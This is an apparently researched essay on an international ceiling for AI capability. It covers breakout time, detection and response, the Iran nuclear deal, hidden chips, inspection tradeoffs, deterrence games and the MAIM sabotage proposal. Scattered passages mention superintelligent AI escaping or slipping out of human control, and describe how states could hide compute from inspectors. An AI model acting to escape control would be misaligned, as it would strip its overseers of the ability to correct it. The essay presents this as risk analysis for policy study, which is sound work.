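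If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the leader won't share at any gap, because it no longer fears losing enough. This is awkward for supporters of a ban, who want to lower the stakes, because doing so could also make the leader less willing to share.

The outcome also depends on the income from ordinary AI. If it is low, a state that is far behind gives up, and there is no race to prevent. If it is very high, both states want to do research however large the gap between them, and no deal holds. AI well below the line is already useful enough that the high-income case should be taken seriously.

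Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive without perfect inspection. In one version of their model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. For some parameter values, cheating is not worth the cost and risk. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. The gap between them then drifts, and the deal may eventually collapse.

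Their historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries, including some that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, refused to sign without something in return, so the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

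Researchers dispute how much of this restraint the bargain explains. Alliances also protected many of the countries that held back, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help made weapons programmes more likely. The treaty let five countries, including China, keep their weapons. Beijing would presumably resist a deal that let other countries keep what China had to go without.

Because the model restrains only the follower, it is also a limited guide to a ceiling that would bind both countries. Under a mutual ceiling, Beijing would not have to promise to come second, but Washington would lose the guaranteed victory that is much of what it gets for sharing. Washington would need other reasons to accept the deal, such as a lower risk of disaster or its larger supply of chips.

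### Level at the line

If China did catch up, rivalry at the line could become calmer or more tense. Each government would know roughly what the other's permitted models could do, because its own could do the same. China would also have less reason to fear that the United States was about to leave it behind. But in most of the race models described earlier, evenly matched rivals take more risks, and each country would know that the first to cross the line might win.

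Suppose each side would need three months to notice that the other had crossed the line, and would then follow at the same speed. While the United States is seven months ahead, it could respond to a Chinese breach and still have a four-month lead. An American breach would leave China ten months behind. Once China catches up, either side could gain a three-month lead by breaking the agreement first.

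Parity therefore makes China safer and the United States less safe. It cuts the largest possible head start from ten months to three, which should calm the rivalry if three months is too short to matter. But if three months is enough to win, both countries have a reason to cross the line first, whereas before parity only the United States could have expected to succeed.

To accept this, Washington would have to believe that its inspectors would notice a Chinese breakout quickly, and that racing was dangerous enough to justify giving up its lead. Beijing would have to believe that it was unlikely to win by continuing, and that American companies had stopped. Release dates would not assure Beijing that they had, because an American company could have a model beyond the line for weeks before outsiders knew.

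## How quickly could a state cross the line?

A few weeks of secrecy would matter little if it took years to get from a legal system to a forbidden one. If it took a few months, other governments might find out too late. Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to cross the line and its possession of a system beyond it. A ceiling is stable only if

breakout time > time to detect the crossing + time to respond

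The response to a violation could be sanctions, force or a race to catch up, as long as it stops the violator from benefiting. If breakout time is too short for others to respond, a state that cheats can expect to succeed, and even a government that would rather comply has to worry that its rival will cheat.

### A year's warning

Negotiators built the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around breakout time. *Coming Up Short*, an essay on later talks with Iran, defines this as the time a country's available centrifuges would need to produce the material for one weapon. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. That share is less than 1% in natural uranium, usually less than 5% in reactor fuel, and about 90% in weapons-grade uranium.

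The Iran nuclear deal limited both Iran's centrifuges and the enriched uranium Iran could feed into them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at 3.67% uranium-235. For at least ten years, the limits would have kept Iran's declared facilities at least a year away from producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on Obama's National Security Council, wrote that the year was meant to give other countries time to respond.

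The stockpile mattered because most of the work of enrichment comes early. By the standard formula for separating isotopes, legal reactor fuel, at 3.67%, has already had nearly three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90% used in bombs, and uranium at 60% has had about 99%. Much of the deal's protection therefore came from limiting how much of this fuel Iran could keep. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contains about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses 25 kilograms as its rule of thumb for one weapon.

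The limits collapsed before January 2026, when the first of them was due to expire. Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the limits. By March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week. A return to the limits would have lengthened it, but to less than a year, because Iran would have kept what it had learned about running more advanced centrifuges.

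Breakout time was only a rough guide to the danger. It was calculated for Iran's declared facilities, though American officials had long thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. It also left out the work of turning the material into a weapon, which American intelligence estimated in 2015 would take about a year. Iran could do that work while it produced the material, so the estimate for a finished weapon was also about a year. Iran also did not rush for a bomb when it could have. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* reports that just before Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran could have made enough material for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks. Inspectors still had regular access, and there was no evidence that Iran was about to build a weapon.

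### The same sum for AI

Negotiators would need a unit for measuring how close a state's AI is to the line. One candidate is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra processing power. A new algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation raises effective compute tenfold.

Suppose that the best legal systems are a hundredfold short of the line in effective compute, or two factors of ten. A state that drops all restraint closes half a factor of ten a month, so it crosses in four months. If its rivals need two months to detect the breakout and three to respond, they are a month late and the agreement fails. If negotiators move the legal limit down by one more factor of ten, breakout takes six months and the agreement holds. These numbers are illustrative, and so are the variations below:

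| Gap to the line | Factors of ten closed per month | Breakout time | Detection plus response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 0.5 | 4 months | 5 months | Fails |
| 1,000-fold | 0.5 | 6 months | 5 months | Holds |
| 100-fold, with detection in two weeks | 0.5 | 4 months | 3.5 months | Holds |
| 1,000-fold, with research twice as fast | 1 | 3 months | 5 months | Fails |

The gap between the legal limit and the line is a safety margin. To create one, negotiators have to forbid some systems that are not dangerous in themselves, so that nobody can get from a legal system to a dangerous one before others react. The margin must be larger than the progress a state could make in the time others need to detect a breakout and respond. If a state advanced about threefold each month, and detection and response took five months, the margin would have to be more than about 300-fold. Each month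 that better inspection saves would allow a legal limit about three times as high.

Detection is a matter of chance. If inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing a breakout in any given month, and the response takes three months, a four-month breakout leaves them one month to notice and a 30% chance of doing so, while a six-month breakout leaves them three months and a 66% chance. They would need a 63% chance each month to be 95% sure of catching the six-month breakout in time.

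The Statement on Superintelligence specifies no such margin. Scher and colleagues provide a large one by aiming to stop before AI can automate AI research. However, their draft agreement lets countries keep running models larger than it would allow anyone to train. A state that broke the agreement would start from those models, so the low training limit lengthens breakout time less than it seems. The draft's ban on research would also have to slow that state's progress.

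### How legal progress shortens breakout time

Breakout time can shrink even if nobody cheats. A state that decides to cross the line can use every chip, method and dataset it has legally acquired by then.

Chips are the simplest case. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, the world's AI compute increases tenfold about every two and a half years. After five years of legal data-centre construction, a state might be able to close a hundredfold gap with one large training run, which it could begin by switching its data centres from serving customers to training. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, makes a similar point in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says that if a deal broke down after some years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much compute as it would otherwise have had, and everything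 would happen faster.

Destroying the new data centres, as Plan A proposes, would remove much of that overhang. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction". But researchers would still know what they had learned in the meantime, just as Iran could not have forgotten how to run its centrifuges. Plan A is therefore designed to get most of its progress from extra chips and to hold back new algorithms, because those would also help a hidden project with few chips.

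One participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's plan proposed the reverse, restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Someone replied that it was among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Restricting chips but not algorithms would leave fewer chips for a breakout but more efficient algorithms to run on them.

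Legal AI research assistants also add to the overhang. A system that designs chips or finds software bugs for a permitted project can do the same work for a forbidden one as soon as its owner changes its instructions. If such assistants doubled the pace of a breakout in the example above, the necessary margin would grow from about 300-fold to 100,000-fold (from 2.5 factors of ten to five). A fixed legal limit would become less safe every year. A rising limit, like Plan A's, would be safe only if detection and response became much faster or if researchers learned to control more capable systems, which would in effect raise the line.

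### How fast would automated research go?

The pace of a breakout is the most uncertain number in the calculation. Much of the theory comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies whether AI could keep improving through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. The theory's central quantity, written here as q, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time researchers double the total effort they have put into it.

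When AI does the research, better software also means more research. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − q)/q) times as long as the one before. That is 11% less time if q is 1.2 and 35% more if q is 0.7. If the first doubling takes two months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 13 months in the first case and about nine years in the second. Evidence from past software progress is too rough to rule out either.

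Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, three years' progress is three factors of ten. The worked example's pace of six factors of ten a year lies between their two cases, so it is fast but not outlandish.

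The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be fully automated soon. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this was the end of 2028. The Plan A scenario supposes that, without a deal, full automation and superintelligence would both have arrived in 2030, at most a year apart. But the date is less certain than this suggests, and Plan A also says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

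Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company thinks is also somewhat high.

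The company's controlled tests are more striking. In one, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another test, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

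Waiting for experiments may hold research back even if AI can do the thinking almost instantly. Suppose 80% of a project's time goes to work that AI can do ten times as fast, and the other 20% to waiting for experiments. The whole project then goes only 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast. Large training runs can take months, and a state in a hurry would probably need at least one. Anthropic says shortages of chips and energy could also slow progress, and that more training may not produce good research judgment. It considers a stall unlikely, since none of the abilities it measures has yet levelled off.

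Models' research judgment improved quickly on one Anthropic test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favors the models because it uses only moments when people had chosen badly.

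Better judgment would make the limits on experiments matter less, because a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many. But Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose which goals to pursue, so for now a state crossing the line would need people to make those choices.

If research accelerates as it approaches the line, a margin of a given size takes longer to cross when it lies farther back. Suppose that in the worked example the first half-factor of ten takes a month and each later one takes 20% less time. The state then crosses a hundredfold gap in about three months instead of four. Lowering the legal limit by another factor of ten adds 2.8 months, compared with two at a constant pace, because the violator does that part of the work with weaker assistants. Breakout then takes about 5.8 months. A line drawn well before automated research would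 therefore give much more warning than one drawn just before superintelligence.

### Finding the chips

A state could break out openly by expelling inspectors and using every chip it had, or secretly by using only the chips it had hidden. An open breakout is fast but warns rivals immediately, while a secret one takes longer because the state has fewer chips to use.

Plan A argues that hidden chips would be too few to matter for a long time. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in large data centres and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC would lead to many of the rest. Inspectors in chip factories would track new ones. Plan A calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and trained the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive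 strategic advantage.

That decade depends on how closely progress follows compute. Suppose a state could cross the line in four months with all its chips. If research speed is proportional to compute, a hidden project with 1.5% of those chips would need about 22 years. If speed follows the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures for today's laboratories suggest, it would need less than three years. The square-root rule may not hold for differences in compute this large, but a hidden project could also get there sooner if it happened to find a better algorithm.

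Participants in the discussion of Plan A disagreed about whether researchers would discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. One thought they probably would. Another attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that depend on large amounts of compute. A third asked what would happen if both governments knew of such an efficient method. Each could then run many superintelligent systems without the other noticing, and limits on large data centres would no longer protect anyone. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a dangerous AI can be trained on the sort of hardware a university owns, no agreement between distrustful countries can work.

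Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips using supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, power consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. They think this is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But thousands of chips is not many for a government. A training run a hundred times the draft's Strict Threshold, finished in four months, would take about 9,500 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, costing about $300 million at 2025 prices. To stay within the rule on small clusters, a cheating state would have to link about 600 groups of 16 chips. That would be slow and awkward, so the state would more likely try to hide them all in one building.

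The record of American export controls shows that chip tracking can miss a lot. Nanos and colleagues counted smuggled chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, equivalent to very roughly a million H100s, or about a hundred times what that run needs. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report by the research group C4ADS, describes chips reaching China through universities, traders in Southeast Asia, and an importer with $4.6 billion of chips that American officials were already examining. But Kondi found these routes in Chinese government records, trade data and company registers, so outsiders can discover a good deal after the fact. Under a ceiling, Beijing would also have promised to declare the chips, and Washington would know roughly how many to expect.

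Inspectors would have to watch declared chips too, because automated researchers are existing models put to work on research, and a data centre full of them may look from the outside much like one answering customers' questions. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they tried seriously. One of its schemes requires them to build special-purpose verification hardware and install it in the data centres. Kokotajlo's team estimates that this would cost single-digit billions of dollars initially and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre, which is little for the companies involved. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology should take one to two years. If states agreed a ceiling tomorrow, detection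 would therefore be slow and uncertain at first, and the ceiling would need its widest margin during that period.

### What inspection gives away

Better inspection would reveal violations sooner, but governments may be less willing to accept it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it threatens the inspected side's security. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the rivals arm instead, even though both would save money by agreeing. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Those rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

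Iran's recent experience shows why a government might fear inspectors. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, which planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The targets included the tunnels where diplomats believe the plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) says Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat.

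There is no sign that the declaration led to the bombing, but another government could easily conclude that it is dangerous to declare a site. The episode also shows that the two terms on the right of the stability condition are not independent. A forceful response may set a programme back but also leave inspectors unable to detect the next attempt.

AI inspection could give away even more. An adversary could use a list of every data centre to choose targets. Inspectors who read training code closely enough to rule out forbidden research would learn the methods that make a company's models better than its rivals', and might find weaknesses that their own government could exploit. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. With a breakout time of six months and a response time of three, inspectors have to detect cheating within three months. Suppose they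 would take six months if they saw only power bills and two weeks if they could read all the code. The two countries would then need a level of access between these that meets the three-month limit and that both can accept. As overhang shortens breakout time, inspection has to become faster and probably more intrusive, so an agreement that both could accept at first might later become impossible.

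Plan A avoids part of this problem by making companies publish their research, which leaves inspectors fewer secrets to steal. It also deliberately exposes new data centres to the rival. That might work for governments that had already accepted being level and vulnerable to each other, but Washington would have to give up its lead in methods first. Special-purpose hardware would be a less drastic solution if it can confirm that a data centre complies with the rules without revealing anything else. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends forming an American consortium to develop such tools and building one fully verifiable data centre as a test. It also recommends that intelligence agencies find ways to monitor foreign compute on their own, which would not need China's consent but might be harder for Beijing to check or trust.

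### Keeping the options open

RAND proposed in 2026 that Washington should not yet choose between a ceiling and a race. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy would have the United States spend money now to keep as many choices open as possible. RAND says the decision should depend on five uncertainties: how close AI is to being too dangerous, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether a government can suppress a rival's programme.

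Different answers favour different policies. If danger is close and restraint is feasible, the United States might seek what RAND calls a moratorium, a verifiable worldwide halt to development above specified thresholds. If restraint fails but suppressing foreign programmes would work, it might stop its own frontier development and use every means to prevent those programmes. If Washington can gain a decisive advantage and thinks it can keep it, a strategy of dominance may make sense, according to RAND.

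In the meantime, RAND would invest in measures that are useful in most of these cases, including tools for monitoring foreign AI systems and data centres, technology to verify agreements, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. The first two would speed up detection and the third would speed up response, so a country that bought them as a hedge would also make a future ceiling more stable. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

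The strategy unavoidably lets overhang grow while Washington waits to decide. Scher and colleagues warn that some advances in AI would make reliable monitoring impossible, and that these become more likely the longer an agreement is delayed. Hedging can also look threatening from abroad. If the United States kept large reserves of chips and research teams ready in case restraint failed, it would shorten its own breakout time, and China would have good reason to do the same.

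## Would standing one step away deter both sides or provoke an attack?

If both countries keep chips and research teams ready in case the agreement fails, each will know that the other could soon build superintelligence. That could make both careful, because neither could build it without provoking the other to follow. But a government that expects its rival to build it also has a reason to go first, even if it would prefer that neither did, so being ready could make both countries nervous too.

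### When does cheating pay?

Take a government that is sure its rival will respect the ceiling. Crossing the line gains it 100 if it succeeds and costs it 50 if others catch it in time, both compared with holding back. If p is the chance of being caught in time, crossing is worth on average

100(1 − p) − 50p

This is zero when p is two thirds, so the ceiling deters this government only if its chance of being caught is higher than that. In the earlier example, inspectors with a 30% chance each month of noticing a breakout had a 66% chance of catching a six-month breakout in time, which is slightly too low to deter this government.

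To deter cheating, the chance of being caught has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. Raising the penalty from 50 to 200 lowers the required chance to one third. Raising the gain from 100 to 1,000, with the penalty still at 50, increases it to 95%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the main penalty for breaking a treaty comes from other countries, which may ostracise the cheat and trade less with it. But that would hardly worry a state that had a decisive strategic advantage, so the penalty has to come before the state gains one.

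Fear of the rival makes cheating more attractive. Suppose the government sees a one-in-five chance that its rival will cross the line and leave it 100 worse off, and thinks it could prevent this by making its own attempt. Holding back now carries an expected loss of 20, and inspectors need more than an 80% chance of catching the government to deter it.

### Crossing out of fear

Even governments that do not want superintelligence could end up racing to build it. Suppose the outcomes are worth this much to each:

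| | China holds back | China crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 each | United States −10, China 2 |
| **United States crosses** | United States 2, China −10 | −2 each |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries. Crossing the line alone is slightly worse, perhaps because the country that crosses might lose control of what it has built. Being left behind is by far the worst outcome.

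If q is the chance that China holds back, the United States gets 3q − 10(1 − q) from holding back and 2q − 2(1 − q) from crossing. The two are equal when q is 8/9, or about 89%. Washington should therefore hold back only if it thinks Beijing is at least that likely to do the same, and Beijing has to be just as confident about Washington.

The threshold is high because one mistake is much worse than the other. A country that crosses when its rival would have held back is worse off by 1, while a country that holds back when its rival crosses is worse off by 8. In *The strategy of conflict*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives the general rule, which he worked out while studying surprise nuclear attack. Holding back makes sense only if the odds that the rival will attack are lower than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from failing to attack by mistake.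 Here the odds must be below one to eight. If a country left behind could recover enough to lose only 4 instead of 10, 67% confidence that the rival would hold back would be enough.

In Schelling's best-known illustration, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on. It seems that a small fear could grow through these layers of suspicion until one of them fires.

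Schelling found that mutual fear does not build on itself between calculating players who both know how likely the other is to attack for no good reason. If both likelihoods are too low to justify attacking first, each player can see that the other has no reason to attack either. If either likelihood is high enough to justify attacking first, both attack. The danger can therefore jump from small to certain when either likelihood passes that threshold, instead of rising gradually.

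Fear builds on itself if people react to danger by becoming jumpier. Schelling's example is a warning system that may mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that feels more threatened will demand less evidence before it acts, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival sees this and demands less evidence too.

The same could happen at an AI ceiling. Suppose each country has a 5% chance of crossing for its own bad reasons, such as a misread intelligence report, plus half the chance it thinks its rival has of crossing. Each country's fear raises the other's until both chances settle at 10%, just below the one in nine (about 11%) at which crossing becomes the better choice in the table. If each country instead adds six tenths of its rival's chance, both chances reach 12.5%, and deliberately crossing becomes the better choice for both. A small increase in how nervous the governments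 are about each other could therefore end the agreement.

### Why promises may not be enough

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argues that two states that both really preferred restraint would probably avoid such an outcome by talking. This is a good objection to treating the table as a forecast, but it holds only if each government knows what the other wants. If Washington privately valued crossing alone at 4 instead of 2, it would prefer to cross even if certain that Beijing would hold back, and it would still have strong reason to say that it wanted restraint.

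Governments know this and discount what they hear. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

Fearon also describes what he calls a commitment problem, in which two sides understand each other perfectly and still cannot keep the peace. In his example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a fair fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, because there is no sheriff and a dead man can't punish his killer for breaking it.

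The danger depends on how much striking first helps. A peaceful settlement lasts only if it gives each state at least as much as a surprise attack would. Suppose the stakes are worth 100, each side would lose 15 by fighting, and either has a 60% chance of winning if it strikes first. Each then needs at least 45 (60 minus 15) from a settlement, and an even split satisfies both. If striking first raises the chance to 70%, each needs 55, and 100 is too little to give both that much. A ban that left the two countries equally advanced, with a large head start for whichever crossed the line first, could move them from the first case to the second.

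But Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages rarely cause wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, they did not conclude that someone would attack regardless of any agreement. He puts more weight on preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started this way.

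Suppose China has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but would have only a 5% chance after the United States crossed the line. The stakes are again worth 100, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War today is therefore worth 30 to each side. The United States would be willing to give China 40 to avoid war, since it would keep 60 instead of getting 30. But once it had crossed the line, it would have no reason to keep giving China that share, because China could no longer usefully threaten to fight. China may therefore attack now, even though both sides know of a deal that would be better for both.

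Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism drives preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over things that will affect future power, such as strategic territory. A ceiling addresses that mechanism directly. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to limit how much stronger it becomes to avoid being attacked, and an American promise not to exceed the ceiling would do this. But China must also believe that the United States could not break that promise before others could react, which is the problem of breakout time.

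### Threatening sabotage

If promises are unreliable, each country might rely on its ability to sabotage the other's project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed this kind of deterrence in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. It would sabotage the rival's project before that happened, starting with covert interference in training runs and, if necessary, escalating to physical attacks on data centres. If every power expects this, none gains by trying for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

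MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. The paper proposes that governments make the threat safer by agreeing on steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and letting each other see what those centres do.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics. They say that fully autonomous AI research is the activity most worth deterring, and some proposals would set the ceiling there. The treaty would then define what each country may not do, and MAIM's threat of sabotage would enforce the ban.

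RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined rival. A country loses its project whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the first sum above, this amounts to a very low penalty for being caught. If that penalty were only 10 instead of 50, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 91% for the threat to deter.

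Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not deter. A rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and if it kept going despite repeated warnings it would reveal its intentions. A ceiling could also strengthen deterrence, because the data centres used for a forbidden project would probably also run the rival's legal AI, so an attack on them could do the rival far more damage than losing the project would. For the same reason, a mistaken attack would be much more harmful.

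### Telling a forbidden project from a legal one

Sabotage can protect a ceiling only if governments attack the right projects. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that they probably couldn't identify them. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data may matter as much and be harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The next surprise might come too quickly for anyone to understand it in time. Spies would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are working on frontier models.

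Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and take it for a breakout, or might miss a real breakout. Even with fairly good monitoring, many alarms would be false because breakouts would be rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of running a forbidden project in any given year, and monitoring detects 90% of such projects but also raises an alarm in 10% of the years when there is none. Only 32% of alarms would then be real, so a government that answered every alarm with sabotage would attack an innocent rival about two times in three.

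Spying has the same drawback as close inspection. An agent who can judge a rival's progress may also learn to copy its methods, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would still fear each other's projects, struggle to monitor them, and have no agreed way to respond. They think there would be time to act, because most forecasts say automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also say frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily. They deny that deterrence needs precise limits. The United States has never specified what size of cyberattack on its infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

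That last comparison offers little reassurance about a ceiling. A vague threat works well against acts that a government can easily avoid, such as blacking out the American power grid. Rivals at a ceiling would work as close to the line as the agreement allowed, so they would need to know where the line was.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney stress the danger of escalation. In 2018 the United States announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If Washington expected this, the threat of Chinese sabotage would not deter it.

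The credibility of a threat to sabotage a project depends on how the risk of attacking compares with the risk of letting the project continue. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that an American project will lead to domination, which it values at −100, and thinks sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping it. Sabotage then reduces its expected loss by 30. If Beijing values nuclear war at −1,000, it should attack only if it thinks the risk of starting one is below 3%. A quiet cyberattack might carry a risk that low, but a missile strike on American soil almost certainly would not.

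Cyberattacks are also the least dependable method. Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies can move a training run elsewhere and rebuild damaged data centres. Future projects may spread their computing across many sites or put it underground. A defender of the paper replied in a comment on their article that countries could agree to keep their computing power centralised for this reason. A ceiling could include such a rule, as Plan A does with data centres that each rival could seize.

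RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, hope their strategy of resilience would deter conflict driven by the belief that the first to reach superintelligence will win.

Vulnerable data centres make a ceiling easier to enforce but reward whoever strikes first, because a country could cripple its rival's AI and then cross the line alone. Data centres that could survive an attack would remove that temptation, but they would also protect a country that cheats. Schelling noticed a similar conflict in his work on missile limits. Concern about surprise attack could favour a higher limit, because a low one can leave so few missiles that an attacker might hope to destroy them all. A sensible compromise for AI might be to protect the systems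 that run existing models and leave the largest training centres exposed, but this would work only while the two kinds remained distinct. The distinction would help little if the forbidden activity were automated research, which uses existing models.

### The Manhattan Trap

MAIM is based on the assumption that countries will attack a rival's bid for superintelligence, and is meant to make that expectation stabilising. Katzke and Futerman also expect such attacks, and conclude from this that nobody should make the bid. They argue against the proposal that the United States should race to superintelligence as it once raced to the atomic bomb.

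People who favour a race to superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China understands this, it must see an American project as a threat to its survival, and it might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a large risk of war. China could fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and the United States has no need to race. The United States could keep its project secret, but that is hard because the project needs enormous data centres. Or China could think it has a good chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

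The United States has a problem whether or not China can steal its research. If China can, it can keep pace and the project gains the United States little, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The paper adds two dangers that would remain even without a war. An AI powerful enough to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. An equally powerful AI that stayed under control would give a few people in the winning country an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

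Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to. Their illustration has the same structure as the table above but much milder payoffs. Read to match the paper's text, it gives each country 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Cooperation is then the better choice if each country thinks the other is at least 11% likely to cooperate, compared with 89% in the earlier table. Both sets of numbers are invented, so the structure of a trust dilemma alone cannot show how much trust a ceiling needs.

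Another of the paper's examples shows how a government could reject restraint while fearing disaster. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. A ceiling that reduced the risk of China building it to below 10% would reverse that choice.

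The argument holds only if leaders believe in the dangers. If a president thought the risk of losing control was negligible and expected no attack, winning alone might look better than mutual restraint. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country is better off crossing the line whatever its rival does, and greater trust would not help. Articles like the one in *Qiushi* suggest that people in both countries take the danger seriously, but they are little evidence of what either leader would do with a chance to win.

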